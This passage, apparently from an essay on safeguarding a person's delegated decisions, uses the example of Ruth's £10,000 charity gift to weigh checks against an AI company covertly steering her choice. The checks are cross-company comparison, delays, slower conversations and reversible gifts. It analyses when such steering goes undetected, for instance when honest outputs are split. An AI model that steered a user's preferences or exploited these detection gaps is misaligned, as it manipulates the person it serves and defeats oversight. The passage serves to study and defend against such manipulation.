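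**Independent extrapolators** help most when Ruth's views are clear. Suppose 90% of honest runs end in B and 10% in A. Two honest companies that each do one run will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If one company steers its run to A, an honest second company will agree with it only 10% of the time, so disagreement is a strong warning.

Comparing one answer from each of two companies won't reveal steering if honest runs are split 40% for B, 35% for A and 25% for C. Two honest companies would agree 34.5% of the time, and an honest company would agree with one that steers to A 35% of the time. They would have to compare many runs to detect the steering. Using a second company also at least doubles the cost and the number of companies that hold a model of Ruth. The companies may also make the same mistakes. On Habermolt, agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models,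 wrote opinions just as similar to one another as the site's own agents did (0.747, compared with 0.745).

**Time to reconsider** would let some of the effect of persuasion wear off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the policy experiments again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Nobody measured what remained after a day or a week, so we can't say how long Ruth should wait. A delay of several months would hurt any charity that needed the money sooner. Waiting also helps only if she thinks about the decision again. If she has already approved A, she may grow to like it more, as *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* notes people often do after choosing an option.

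The company could also slow the conversation. In the experiments, the AI normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and people felt they had learned less. A slower system would put less pressure on Ruth, but it would also give her less information, some of which she might want.

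**Easy reversal** lets Ruth change her mind for any reason, so she doesn't have to detect steering. The company could hold the £10,000 for 30 days after she approves and return it if she asks. Charities would find such gifts harder to plan around, and once the money has gone, the company could refund her only at its own expense. Ruth also has to remember that she can reverse the decision, and the low rate of revisions on Habermolt suggests that many people in her position would never do so.

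Reversal is harder when one mistake has affected many decisions. On Habermolt, a correction can update the agent's notes and change what it writes in future, but similar opinions the agent has already submitted have to be found and fixed by hand. Ruth's company could reduce this work by recording which facts about her influenced each gift. If she then told it that she had supported A for years only because a colleague kept asking, it could show her every gift those donations had influenced, including the ones she can no longer get back.
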